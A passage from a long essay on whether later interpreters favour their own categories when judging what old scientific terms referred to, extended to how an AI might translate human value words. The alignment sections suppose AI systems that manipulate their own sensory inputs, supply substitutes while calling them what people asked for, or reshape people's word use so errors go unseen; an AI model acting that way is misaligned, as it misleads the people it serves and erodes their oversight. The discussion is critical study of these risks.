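| "Ether" referred to the electromagnetic field | For | Against | For |
| Newton's "mass" referred to rest mass | For | Against | For |
| Newton's "mass" partially denoted two quantities | Partly | Against | Against |
| "Dephlogisticated air" referred to oxygen only in some uses | Partly | Partly | Against |

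Every verdict gets at least partial support from either continuity or elimination, which is why "flattering" explains too much.

A preference for brevity fits the verdicts better, matching seven of the nine. But nearly any verdict of the form "the word referred to such-and-such" counts as brief, and these nine are a selection of famous disputes. More importantly, the table leaves out how badly each translation fits. "Electron" may be both the shortest translation of Bohr's word and the best one when length and misfit are counted together, in which case choosing it is no sign of bias. Habashi comes closest to openly preferring brevity, since he chose electrons as the modern counterpart of phlogiston because that was simpler. Field and Kitcher accepted complicated verdicts because they thought the simple ones fitted too badly, so judges can evidently overcome a preference for brevity, if they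 have one.

### Hindsight in the laboratory

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff studied how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement of the past. He gave students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as the war that began in 1814 between British forces in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account. The others were split into groups, and each group also read a final sentence that gave a different outcome. For the Gurkha war, the outcomes were a British victory, a Gurkha victory, a stalemate with a peace settlement and a stalemate without one. Everyone then estimated from the account how likely each outcome had been.

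Fischhoff made 24 comparisons of this kind, and in every one the students gave an outcome a higher probability if they thought it had happened. The average difference was about 11 percentage points. Their belief about the outcome also changed which facts they thought important. Students who believed the British had won considered it highly relevant that British officers learned caution after some sharp defeats, but those who believed the Gurkhas had won did not.

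In another of the experiments, students who thought they knew the outcome guessed how students who didn't know it had answered. Their guesses were about 9 points higher than those of people who made the same guess without being given an outcome. Somebody who knows modern chemistry and asks what Priestley could reasonably have believed is in much the same position.

Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one success and two failures. In the success, Chen and colleagues (2021) tested 890 people and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. *Hindsight Bias*, a replication by Seda and colleagues (2025) with 431 people in Brazil, found no significant difference and a pooled estimate of only 0.12. This study and the other failure, by Pinto (2024), both looked at depressive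 symptoms and stated their results in almost the same words, so they may not be independent.

The wider literature suggests that hindsight bias is real but modest. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias* (Guilbault, Bryant and colleagues, 2004) combined 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39. At that size, the typical person who knows the outcome rates it as more probable than do about 65 per cent of people who don't know it. Another meta-analysis, *The hindsight bias*, covered 122 studies and found a correlation of 0.17, equivalent to about 0.35 on the same scale. Guilbault and colleagues also found smaller effects for real events and case histories than for general-knowledge questions, and interpreting an old text is more like a case history.

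It is less clear whether people can correct for hindsight. Fischhoff's students could hardly do so when he told them to answer as if they didn't know the outcome, and Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it. But in an experiment reported in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who first judged an outcome in hindsight gave it 59 per cent on average. When the researchers then asked them to judge it from foresight, their average fell to 49 per cent, a drop about as large as the bias itself.

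Hindsight doesn't always make the past look inevitable. In *Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes*, people remembered their expectations as closer to the outcome than they had been, but rated the outcome as less foreseeable and less inevitable than they had beforehand.

None of these experiments tested judgements about what a word referred to, and they give little support to the idea that judges are flattering themselves. Fischhoff's students had no stake in the Gurkha war. *The hindsight bias* likewise suggests that the bias has mainly cognitive causes, not motivational ones, because of an asymmetry in the effect. Someone who overestimates how much Priestley could have known may simply be unable to imagine not knowing about oxygen. It is also hard to say which verdict this bias would favour, since it could make Priestley seem to have been working towards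 oxygen, which suggests continuity, or make the faults of phlogiston seem obvious, which suggests elimination.

Later judges also have an advantage, because learning about gases makes someone a better judge of what was in Priestley's jar. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß and colleagues, 2023) reports that after people learned facts about other things of the same kind, they misremembered their old estimates but also made better estimates for new objects. The process that distorts our picture of what people used to think may therefore be part of how we learn.

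### How scientists write their own history

Scientists' descriptions of their predecessors give more direct evidence. Kuhn argued in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* that textbooks hide the revolutions that produced them. Textbook writers have to teach the current theory, so they mention only the parts of older work that students can easily see as contributions to it. After a revolution they rewrite the textbooks, and the science looks cumulative again.

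Some of Kuhn's examples are later judgements about what earlier scientists meant. Newton credited Galileo with discovering that the constant force of gravity makes a body fall a distance proportional to the square of the time. Galileo's theorem does take that form when restated in Newton's terms, but Galileo rarely mentioned forces when he discussed falling bodies, let alone a uniform gravitational force. Chemistry textbooks credit Robert Boyle with a nearly modern definition of "element". Boyle said he was only paraphrasing a traditional idea, and he gave the definition to argue that elements do not exist.

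Scientists can make the same mistake about themselves. John Dalton left three incompatible accounts of how he arrived at his atomic theory. All of them suggest that he had long been interested in the problem he later became famous for solving, that of the proportions in which chemicals combine. Kuhn thinks the problem occurred to Dalton only along with its solution, when his work was nearly complete. This is another reason to be cautious about Putnam's appeal to Bohr's later usage.

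The textbooks Kuhn described show a preference for continuity, but the historian Adrian Wilson argues in *Science's Imagined Pasts* (2017) that scientists also exaggerate change. Lavoisier announced his own revolution in chemistry. Max Planck defined "classical" physics by contrast with his new physics, and according to Wilson there had been no such thing before. Wilson thinks scientists also manufactured the break in the "Darwinian revolution". He traces the idea that scientists exaggerate change to the sociologist Augustine Brannigan, who argued in 1981 that "discovery" is an honour scientists award afterwards to justify their current work.

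Brannigan's main example was Mendel. On the usual account, Mendel founded genetics, everyone forgot his work, and three biologists rediscovered it in 1900. Brannigan replied that researchers studying hybrids had cited the work widely, and that Mendel had been working on hybridisation as an alternative to evolution. William Bateson and others then used his results to explain inheritance in a way that supported evolution, and to attack colleagues who thought species change only by small steps. If Brannigan is right, Putnam was wrong to say that the gene of molecular biology is surely what Mendel intended to talk about.

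One person can also have both preferences, as Bateson did. He promoted Mendel's discovery as a new beginning, but in 1909 he also traced Mendel's field back to ten earlier naturalists. He said that, if we could ask them, they would tell us they had been seeking the laws of hereditary transmission. Wilson compares this with Newton's treatment of Galileo.

Some of the distortions Wilson collects are closer to a preference for brevity. The physicist M. A. B. Whitaker coined the word "quasi-history" in 1979 for histories that scientists rewrite to follow the logical order of the physics. Such an account need not exaggerate continuity or change, but it is easier to teach. The historian Simon Schaffer argued that nineteenth-century writers turned discovery from a long process involving many people into a single act by a genius. The sentence "Lavoisier discovered oxygen" is shorter than a full account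 of what happened. Timothy Alborn then criticised Schaffer for oversimplifying the history himself, so the habit is not confined to scientists.

This evidence is closer to our subject than the experiments because it concerns real scientists and their predecessors. But it consists of striking examples, and nobody has counted how often scientists get their predecessors right. Wilson leaves the question of which disciplines favour continuity, and in what circumstances, to future research. Until historians answer it, no one can use his examples to predict what a particular group of scientists will say about a particular word.

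### Is simplicity a good guide to reference?

An interpreter has good reasons to prefer short translations. If length carried no penalty, an interpreter could translate "phlogiston" differently in each of Stahl's sentences and make him right about everything, but we would learn nothing about Stahl. Preferring short translations therefore also limits how charitable an interpreter can be.

The philosopher David Lewis (1984), in *Putnam's Paradox*, offers a deeper reason. He was answering an argument Putnam developed after turning against his earlier realism. Any consistent theory is true under some assignment of referents, as long as the world contains enough things. If our words are tied to things only by our intention to say what is true, nothing rules that assignment out, and our best theory can't be false. Lewis found this conclusion incredible and inferred that something besides our intentions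 must limit what words can refer to.

Lewis proposes that some things are more eligible to be meant than others, because they correspond to real divisions in nature. The class of silver things is more eligible than the class of metal things, which is more eligible than the class of green things. Grue things come lower still, though far above the countless classes whose members have nothing in common. The correct interpretation strikes the best balance between choosing eligible referents and making what speakers say true. Lewis still allows a word to have a poor referent, as "grue" does because Goodman defined it that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics* notes that he meant the proposal to explain the content of thoughts as well as words.

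This gives Lewis an answer to the problem about vocabulary. He takes the most eligible properties to be the fundamental ones of physics, such as charge. Other properties are more eligible the shorter the chain of definitions needed to define them from these. The chain is long for cats and puddles and much longer for a random assortment of objects. Eligibility is thus something like description length in a privileged vocabulary that no judge chooses. Since physicists discover which properties are fundamental, people who know later physics are better placed to say what earlier speakers meant, and their apparent bias towards their own categories would often lead them to the truth.

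If there are such divisions in nature, Lewis is right that a judge should take them into account. Few people will insist that English speakers in 1800 might have meant grue. But the defence works only to the extent that the successor theory has found the real divisions. Lewis thinks physicalists will expect present-day physics to come close. In 1788 a supporter of Lavoisier could have said the same about caloric, which was then a short and apparently fundamental translation of "phlogiston".

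Eligibility also doesn't settle close cases. Lewis counts Newton's "mass" as a case of moderate indeterminacy and says that the weight of eligibility relative to truth is itself vague. A judge who picks one of two highly eligible candidates because it has the shorter name can't appeal to Lewis.

Lewis's argument also concerns the things words refer to, and has little bearing on the rule that assigns them. Kitcher's reading of "dephlogisticated air" uses nothing less eligible than oxygen. It is long because it lists the occasions on which the phrase referred to oxygen and those on which it referred to nothing. An objection to a long rule has to rest on what the speaker thought, as Sankey's did when he pointed out that Priestley thought he was talking about one substance.

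Chang makes a different case for modern categories. He says the categories used by the people a historian studies may not give the most informative description of what those people did. That is true, and a teacher may do well to say "oxygen". But Chang is talking about description and explanation. He treats what the people themselves thought as a separate question, which a verdict about reference usually has to answer.

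### What a fair test would need

The historical record is poor evidence for bias, because in most cases the translation that best suits the successor theory is also the best supported. A test has to separate the influence of the theory from that of the evidence. Fischhoff did something similar by telling different groups that the same war had ended differently.

Researchers could adapt his design to an invented science. They would write a hundred sentences attributed to its early practitioners, all containing the same unfamiliar word, and two successor theories that make exactly the same predictions. One theory would have a name for property A but need a long phrase for property B, and the other would do the reverse. Both properties would fit the old sentences equally well. Participants would learn one theory, chosen at random, and then say what the early practitioners had been referring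 to with the word. If most of them chose the property their own theory had a name for, the vocabulary must have made the difference, since both groups would have the same evidence.

That would show a preference for brevity but not a bias, because it is reasonable to break a tie in favour of the shorter translation. To find a bias, the researchers would have to make the named property fit progressively worse and count how many misfits participants accepted before switching to the long phrase. They would need to state beforehand how they count misfits and how many make a switch reasonable. They could also check whether people are more generous to their own side by allowing "it referred to nothing" as an answer, and by telling some participants that the early practitioners founded the successor theory's school and telling others that they opposed it.

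Nobody seems to have run this experiment. Its main weakness is that volunteers who learned a theory that morning may not care about it as chemists care about chemistry. A study of real verdicts would avoid that problem, but it would have to choose its words at random, perhaps from the indexes of old textbooks, instead of returning to phlogiston and the ether. It would also need readers who know the period well enough to mark the misfits but don't know which theory won, and such readers would be hard to find.

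## What changes when the later judge is an AI interpreting human values?

So far, the later judges have been people looking back at a replaced science, and a wrong verdict on "phlogiston" harms nobody. An AI meant to act on what people value could be in the same position with more at stake. People state their values in words like "happiness", "freedom" and "company", which belong to an everyday picture of the world. An AI with a more accurate picture has to decide what, if anything, those words refer to in it. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems do what people want, call such a picture an ontology, meaning the kinds of things and properties a theory or agent uses to describe the world.

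### Carrying a goal into a new ontology

De Blanc (2011) gives an early formal treatment in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He considers an agent with a utility function, a rule that scores how good each state of the world is. Suppose the agent learned classical physics, and its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If its designers then give it a quantum ontology in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, the agent can no longer use the rule to judge which states are good. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

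The designers could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the agent's own sensory inputs, which stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this because designers care about what happens in the world. An agent that cared only about its inputs might manipulate them.

His solution is a map, φ, from the states of the new ontology to the states of the old one. The value of a new state *s* is *U*(φ(*s*)), the value that the old utility function *U* assigns to the corresponding old state. If a new state could correspond to several old ones, φ assigns each a probability and the agent uses the probability-weighted average of their values.

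To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second map, from old states to new ones, and checks how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions. If we translate a new state into the old ontology, use the old model to predict what an action will do, and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should agree about what the agent will sense. De Blanc adds up the mismatches, using a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

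He tried this on an agent that thinks it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. A program started from random maps and improved them step by step, and the best result from ten runs was this:

| Square in the five-square corridor | Square it counts as in the four-square corridor |
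|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (probability 0.496) |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 |

The agent therefore gives the right end a value of 1 and every other square 0, as de Blanc thought it should. The case is easy because the agent can see when it is at the right end, whichever model it uses. If its goal had been to stand in the third square of the old corridor, the same map would have given the fourth square a value of 1 and the middle square a value of 0.496. Field would say that "third square" partially denotes both. De Blanc's agent goes further and averages over the possibilities, as if its designers had meant one particular square and it didn't know which.

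De Blanc deliberately favours maps that are close to one-to-one. He argues that both models describe the same reality, so they should resemble it and therefore each other. Putnam defended continuity of reference similarly, on the grounds that old theories are often limiting cases of new ones. Both arguments are weak in the same way, because some old theories do not resemble their successors. De Blanc's measure also rules out the possibility that an old state corresponds to nothing. The mismatch would be infinite if the agent used to think it could reach some old state and no new state matched that state even partly. An agent that once believed in phlogiston would therefore have to interpret "full of phlogiston" as describing something in its new model.

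De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large ontologies. srconstantin (2015), in *What's a good ontology?*, reads it as a proposal about small changes and thinks much work remains to determine which changes leave a model's answers the same. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022), Armstrong, an alignment researcher, similarly says that a car painted a slightly different colour is obviously still a car, but that after an extreme change of ontology it can be quite unclear what to do.

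### Rescuing what people value

In Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes that learning what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. He imagines people who value warmth for its own sake, wherever it occurs. Physicists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and some people conclude that heat doesn't exist, and despair. Yudkowsky replies that warm water still contains heat, which consists of moving particles. People should now feel about the motion as they felt about the warmth, and anyone who preferred a warm summer to a cold winter can go on doing so.

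Yudkowsky's rule is close to Putnam's principle of the benefit of the doubt, but it recommends what to value from now on, whereas Putnam was making a claim about what Bohr's word referred to. The wish to save realism was no evidence for Putnam's claim, but someone's wish to go on caring about warmth is a good reason to do so. Yudkowsky admits that a person who stopped caring about warmth would be just as consistent, so he appeals to the intuitions of people who haven't yet decided. This defence works only for people deciding their own values. An AI that applies the rule to somebody else's values is, like Putnam, making a claim, in this case about what that person cares about, and needs evidence for it.

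The rule is also harder to apply when the old idea was muddled. Suppose people had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, then learned from physics that the two were different. They might keep valuing both, or they might change their minds about one.

Yudkowsky also discusses people who believed that heat was caloric and that caloric made warmth good. They could look for the closest thing to caloric that exists, which might be electricity. He thinks they would do better to start again from their original feeling for warmth. That is sensible, and it shows why finding the nearest modern counterpart of a word can be a poor way to preserve a value. But it is hard to say how far back to go. Arbital points out that belief in souls created equal by God helped produce opposition to slavery. An interpreter who removed every value that grew out of a factual mistake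 might remove that opposition too.

One suggestion is to reject any method of interpretation that produces results that horrify us. Yudkowsky himself raises the difficulty that the ancient Greeks might have been horrified by how little we value a glorious death in battle.

Arbital introduces a companion article, on what people would want if they knew all the facts, with an example. Someone asks you for orange juice, you know there is none in the refrigerator, and you have to decide whether to bring lemonade instead. The heat example doesn't raise this question because moving particles do everything that heat was known to do. Most values have no such complete replacement, so whether a substitute is acceptable depends on what the person wanted the original for. A reader of Yudkowsky's article objected that warmth as we feel it is the basic thing, and that moving particles are only a model of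 it. If so, physics never threatened the value, and it didn't need rescuing.

Another objection is that several rescues may be equally reasonable. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two people who both refuse to coerce others. Both come to see themselves as made up of many parts with different aims, such as a career, relationships and morality. One decides that the moral part may bully the rest through guilt, since no other person is involved. The other decides that this is coercion too. They began with nearly the same value and learned the same thing, but they end up with very different values.

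Better theories can also bring people's values closer together. An egoist who becomes convinced that personal identity is a matter of degree may start to care about people who are partly him, and so move closer to someone who cares about everybody. *Science-informed normativity* treats it as an open question how often better theories bring values together or drive them apart. Where values move apart, an AI cannot discover the correct translation by improving its theory.

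### Whose concepts should the AI use?

De Blanc's agent translates its own goals, but an AI that serves people has to translate theirs. The alignment researcher John Wentworth explains why this is difficult in *The Pointers Problem*. People value things they infer but do not observe. For example, they want strangers to be happy, not just to look happy. So the AI should go by how the world actually is. But "happy strangers" is part of people's picture of the world, and some things in that picture don't exist. If somebody wants ghosts to be happy, it is unclear what the AI should do.

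In Wentworth's dilemma, an AI that uses people's model of the world may make bad predictions, while one that uses its own model may find that what people value isn't defined in it. He doesn't think every case is hopeless. Trees, for example, form a pattern that recurs all over the Earth, and you can learn something about the others by examining one, so even an alien with a very different ontology could recognise what "tree" refers to. This resembles Lewis's idea that some things are more eligible to be meant than others.

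In the discussion under *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, argued that nobody should impose a method of translation from outside, because people have preferences about how their values are translated. His example was people who justify almost everything they do as making their ancestors happy, and then learn that their ancestors are not around to be happy or sad. They might give up the values that depended on this belief, keep all the same values without the justification, keep the justification in a more abstract sense, or keep most of their values and revise those that ancestor worship had distorted. Demski wants the AI to learn which of these responses people would endorse. Wentworth agreed that there is no obviously correct way to handle the failures, but still expected a general method of matching concepts to work in most cases and to report an error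 in cases like the ghosts.

Another commenter thought the AI should simply find out what concepts people have, adjust them in ways people would endorse on reflection, and use the adjusted concepts. Demski agreed, but said many people had objected when he proposed something similar in 2018, because they thought the AI should use its own, better concepts.

That earlier proposal, *Policy Alignment*, is about beliefs more than concepts. Suppose an AI knows exactly what people value and thinks a plan will serve those values very well. People think it will be a disaster, and there is no time to find out who is right. An AI that combines people's values with its own beliefs will carry out the plan. Demski prefers an AI that does what people would want it to do given their own beliefs, and that AI would not carry out the plan. He grants that human beliefs are often poor, but notes that people can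 decide to trust a better-informed source, and the AI may then use it.

A critic replied that an AI that knows the winning lottery numbers should buy the ticket, even if its owner would object. Demski answered that the owner has no reason to want this if he thinks the AI is unreliable about lotteries. The critic has a point about lotteries, because the draw will soon show who was right. But an AI can't use its record of successful predictions to show that it has understood a value word correctly, because two readings of the word can be consistent with the same predictions.

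One commenter under *The Pointers Problem* suggested that an AI might use a familiar word for something quite different, as physicists have done with "gravity" in successive theories, and wondered how far Kuhn's arguments would apply. In his example, someone asks an AI for a fusion power generator. The person's concept of a generator includes safety precautions, but the AI's might cover only the most efficient way of producing fusion.

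Language models already understand what people mean when they ask for the butter, which shows that an AI can acquire human concepts without anyone defining them. A later commenter therefore saw little reason to worry about the problem. But butter is an easy case, because any sensible interpretation of the word refers to the same thing on the table.

### How this differs from judging dead scientists

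Putnam's principle assumes that earlier scientists would have accepted a repaired version of their descriptions, but nobody can ask Mendel or Dalton whether they would have. The people whose values an AI interprets are alive and can object, so the AI has evidence that historians lack. Their answers may depend, however, on how it puts the question. Someone who has just heard a persuasive account of happiness as a pattern of brain activity may agree that this was what she meant all along, just as the islanders who met an aeroplane were sure that they had always used "ave" in the same way.

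People may also not want to defer to an AI about their values. A man who bought a gold ring in 1700 wanted real gold, and would have welcomed a chemist who could tell it from brass. Someone who wants to know whether a mushroom is safe to eat has the same reason to accept an AI's verdict. But suppose an AI tells a widow she is not lonely, because its best theory of loneliness counts her conversations with a machine as company. She can accept everything the AI says about her brain and still reject its conclusion, and it is hard to name a fact she has overlooked.

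The largest difference is that the AI may act on its verdict. If it prefers continuity too strongly, it will supply a substitute and describe it as what people asked for. If it prefers elimination, it may conclude that a value refers to nothing and stop pursuing it. Some philosophers already deny that beliefs and desires exist, and an AI that agreed might decide that there are no desires to satisfy. If it prefers brevity, it may leave out a condition that people never thought to mention.

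Such actions can also destroy the evidence that the verdict was wrong, because an AI, unlike a historian misreading Galileo, can change how the people it interprets use their words. Suppose an AI decides that talking to a machine counts as company, and provides a great deal of such conversation. Children who grow up with these machines may call it company without hesitation. A temporal externalist, who lets later usage help settle earlier meaning, might then have to say that the AI had understood the children's grandparents correctly.

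### An illustration with invented numbers

A calculation shows how a preference for brevity could mislead an interpreter that handles its evidence correctly. Suppose an AI is working out what people mean when they say they value company. On a short reading, somebody has company when something talks with them as a friend would. On a longer reading, whatever is talking must also be aware of them and have chosen to be there. The two readings agreed on all ordinary cases as long as only people could hold such conversations. Say the short reading takes 20 bits to state in the AI's vocabulary and the longer one takes 50.

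If the AI halves a reading's starting probability for each extra bit, the odds in favour of the short reading are 2³⁰ to 1, or about a billion to one. The AI then observes that a woman whose friend dropped in for tea says she had company. Both readings predict this equally well, so the odds don't change, however many similar cases the AI observes.

Now suppose the AI asks ten people about disputed cases, such as a man who talks every evening to a program that is aware of nothing, and all ten judgements favour the longer reading. If each judgement independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, each is nine times as probable on the longer reading as on the short one. Together they multiply the odds by 9¹⁰, about 3.5 billion, or about 32 bits. That is just enough to overcome the 30-bit difference and put the longer reading ahead by about 3 to 1. With only nine judgements, the short reading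 would still have been ahead by nearly 3 to 1, and if one of the ten people had disagreed, it would have been ahead by about 25 to 1.

The AI in this example gives all its evidence full weight, so it has no bias by the previous section's standard. It will still be almost certain of the wrong reading if nobody asks about the cases where the readings differ. Nobody could detect this error from its record in ordinary life, where it has been right about "company" every time.

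The result depends heavily on treating the ten judgements as independent. Suppose the AI allows a 1 per cent chance that everyone shares a prejudice against machines and would give the same answer whatever "company" really meant. Ten unanimous judgements are then only about 35 times as probable on the longer reading as on the short one, and the short one is still favoured by roughly 30 million to 1. Asking more people would not help, because a shared prejudice would explain a thousand matching answers as easily as ten. People have shared mistakes before, as they did about whales, but anatomy provided independent evidence about whales. It is much less clear what evidence could show that everyone is wrong about what they value.

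*Policy Alignment* describes a more general form of this difficulty, drawn from Armstrong's work. An interpreter can attribute any values to people by assuming they are irrational in whatever way makes those values fit their behavior, and preferring simpler hypotheses does not seem to solve the problem.

The 30-bit difference also depends on the AI's vocabulary. If both readings had taken the same number of bits to state, a single judgement would have put the reading that is now longer ahead by 9 to 1. So it matters whether human distinctions take many bits to state in the concepts that actual AI systems have.

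### Do language models compress concepts more than people do?

Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *From Tokens to Thoughts*. They took 1,049 items in 34 categories from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s, in which people had rated, for instance, how good an example of furniture a chair is. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and words it treats as similar have embeddings close together. For each of more than 40 language models, Shani and colleagues clustered the items' embeddings and compared the clusters with the human categories.

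The clusters matched fairly well. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is a perfect match, the models averaged about 0.55 at their best layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60 and did as well as models a hundred times larger. The models did worse at reproducing differences within a category. People rate a robin as a more typical bird than a penguin, but for most models, such ratings had a correlation below 0.2 with how close an item's embedding was to its category's embedding.

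Shani and colleagues compared the efficiency of different ways of grouping the items by giving each a score with two parts. The first is the number of bits needed to say which group an item belongs to, which is 3 bits for eight groups of equal size. The second is how spread out the embeddings are within each group. A lower total means a better balance between short descriptions and faithful ones. The models' clusters scored lower than the human categories every time, and the researchers conclude that models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" concepts that preserve more nuance.

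This conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. The score measures spread by distances between embeddings, and the clustering method is designed to make that spread small. Nobody chose the category "furniture" to be compact in a language model's embeddings, so human categories were likely to score worse, much as "grue" looks complicated to anyone who grew up with "green". The result does suggest that human categories can be complicated to state in a model's terms, as in the illustration.

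The study has other limits. It needed access to embeddings, so it left out closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and its largest model had 72 billion parameters. Embeddings also may not show how a model would answer if someone asked it which bird is more typical. The efficiency scores did not correlate significantly with the models' results on a standard test of knowledge.

Other work makes human concepts look very efficient. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a finding that the colour vocabularies of more than a hundred languages are close to the theoretical optimum. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) explains the measure, which penalises a vocabulary for how much its words reveal about the speaker's exact meaning and rewards it for how much they tell a listener about the world. Researchers have applied the same method to words for persons,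 words like "this" and "that", and grammatical tense. This method rewards successful communication between people, whereas Shani and colleagues rewarded compactness in a model's embeddings, so human concepts can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

*The Wittgensteinian Representation Hypothesis* (2026) even argues that compression should make models more like us, because human language is already a highly optimised compression of experience and any well-trained model that discards irrelevant information will move towards a similar structure. If that is right, the short reading in an AI's vocabulary would usually be the human one too. But the argument is a theoretical interpretation of why language representations tend to be compact, and it concerns the general structure of a model's concepts. Two concepts of company could fit that structure and still apply differently to the man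 and his program.

These measurements also concern birds, furniture, colours and grammar. Nobody seems to have measured how many bits the competing readings of a word like "consent" or "company" would take in a real model's vocabulary, so the difference of 30 bits is still a guess.

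## How could an interpreter's preference for its own categories be checked?

People could look for an interpreter's preference for its own categories without knowing how many bits each reading takes. Prospective criteria would prevent this preference by fixing what a word refers to before the new theory is developed, but an AI interpreting people's values already has its theory. The interpreter can still ask the people whose words they are, measure how complex a translation is in their vocabulary as well as its own, act only where rival translations agree, or bring in other interpreters who lack the new theory.

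### Asking the people whose words they are

An interpreter can check its reading by asking the speaker. Suppose an AI thinks that an evening's talk with a program counts as company. It can explain to a widow what the program does and how it proposes to use "company", then ask whether that is what she means by the word. If she says no, that is strong evidence against the translation, but a yes is weaker evidence because the explanation may have persuaded her. Historians can't use this check because their speakers are dead.

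The check works only if people can understand the new categories well enough to judge them. Some evidence comes from chess, where programs have long played better than any human. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned the game by playing against itself. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched the program for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

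When AlphaZero chooses a move, it explores many possible continuations. Researchers compared the continuation it preferred with ones it rejected, and looked for patterns in the network's internal activity that consistently told them apart. They called these patterns concepts and kept only those they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of them. They then dropped 27.1 per cent of the remainder as not new enough.

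Four grandmasters who had all held world championship titles took part. Each first tried four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's continuations and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts, without ever being given a description of the concepts in words.

| Grandmaster | Solved before teaching | Solved after teaching |
|---|---|---|
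| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The four grandmasters' combined score rose from 25 per cent to 47 per cent. They improved on eight of the thirteen concepts, stayed level on three and got worse on two. This suggests that experts can learn some of a stronger system's categories from examples alone. But the study was small and had no untaught comparison group, and Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. The results are also weak evidence about the concepts that the researchers had filtered out, and an AI's concept of company might be as hard to teach as those.

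A more serious problem for our purposes is that an answer was "correct" only if it matched AlphaZero's own move. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that players sometimes noticed AlphaZero's move and rejected it. The scoring counts that as a failure, which is reasonable in chess because AlphaZero would probably win the game. But no game can settle whether a program counts as company, and someone who understands the AI's category on that question and rejects it may well be right.

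An interviewer should therefore test understanding and acceptance separately. The widow could first predict how the AI would classify a phone call from her sister, a radio phone-in and a chat with the program. If she predicts correctly, she understands the AI's category, and the interviewer can then ask whether that category matches her own.

But even learning to predict another party's judgements can change what people think. In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 240 people to chat with either talkie, a language model trained only on text from before 1931, or GPT-5.5. Participants then predicted how their model would judge four morally contested situations. People tend to overestimate how moral past societies were, and this tendency weakened more among those who had talked to talkie. The change may well have been an improvement, but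 it took only one short session. A session about company could similarly change the widow's idea of company before anyone asked her about it.

Researchers could measure this by giving different people different accurate explanations. One might begin with what the program's conversation shares with a friend's, and another with what it lacks. If 80 per cent of people accept the translation after the first and 30 per cent after the second, their answers mostly reflect the explanation. If the figures are 75 and 70, the answers are better evidence. If the AI wrote all the explanations, they could still be biased in the same direction, so someone who rejects the translation should write at least one.

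This takes people a lot of time, and nobody could do it for every word. Schut and colleagues gave each grandmaster only 36 to 48 puzzles because each one needed long analysis. They tested the teaching but did not ask anyone to accept or reject a translation.

### Counting the cost in both vocabularies

A translation may look simple only because the new theory has a word for the proposed referent. To correct for this, an interpreter can describe the referent in both the new and old vocabularies and average the lengths of the two descriptions. The description in the old vocabulary must not use the disputed word itself, or it would always be one word long.

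"Oxygen" does well as a translation of "dephlogisticated air", because Priestley could have described it as the air that comes off when one heats the red calx of mercury. "Electrons" does badly as a translation of Stahl's "phlogiston", because an interpreter would have to teach Stahl a good deal of physics before he could single out electrons. For Newton's "mass", the check doesn't decide between rest mass and relativistic mass, but it removes the unfair advantage rest mass gets from having the shorter name today. Newton could have described relativistic mass very briefly, as quantity of motion divided by velocity.

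The same correction would help with the invented numbers for "company", where the short reading took 20 bits in the AI's vocabulary and the longer one took 50. Suppose the short reading takes 35 bits in everyday words and the longer one takes 25. The two readings then average 27.5 and 37.5 bits, so the starting odds in favour of the short reading fall from about a billion to one to about a thousand to one. Four unanimous, independent human judgements would then be enough to overturn those odds, instead of ten.

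One weakness is that a vague description, such as "whatever makes things burn", can also be very short in the old vocabulary, so the interpreter still has to count misfits. Someone also has to decide which of Stahl's terms were basic, and a historian who wants a particular result could choose the ones that produce it.

Schut and colleagues did something similar when they measured how new a concept was. They recorded AlphaZero's internal activity on positions from grandmasters' games and from its own games, and extracted a set of basic patterns from each. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it more accurately than the patterns from grandmasters' games. They wanted to find concepts that humans lack, but an auditor could use the same comparison to flag translations that may be simple only in the machine's terms.

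However, both sets of patterns came from AlphaZero's network. The "human" vocabulary was drawn from AlphaZero's representations of human games, so it would miss any distinction that players make and AlphaZero ignores. An auditor of an AI's concept of company would need a measure of human vocabulary that doesn't come from the AI, such as people's own judgements of which cases are alike.

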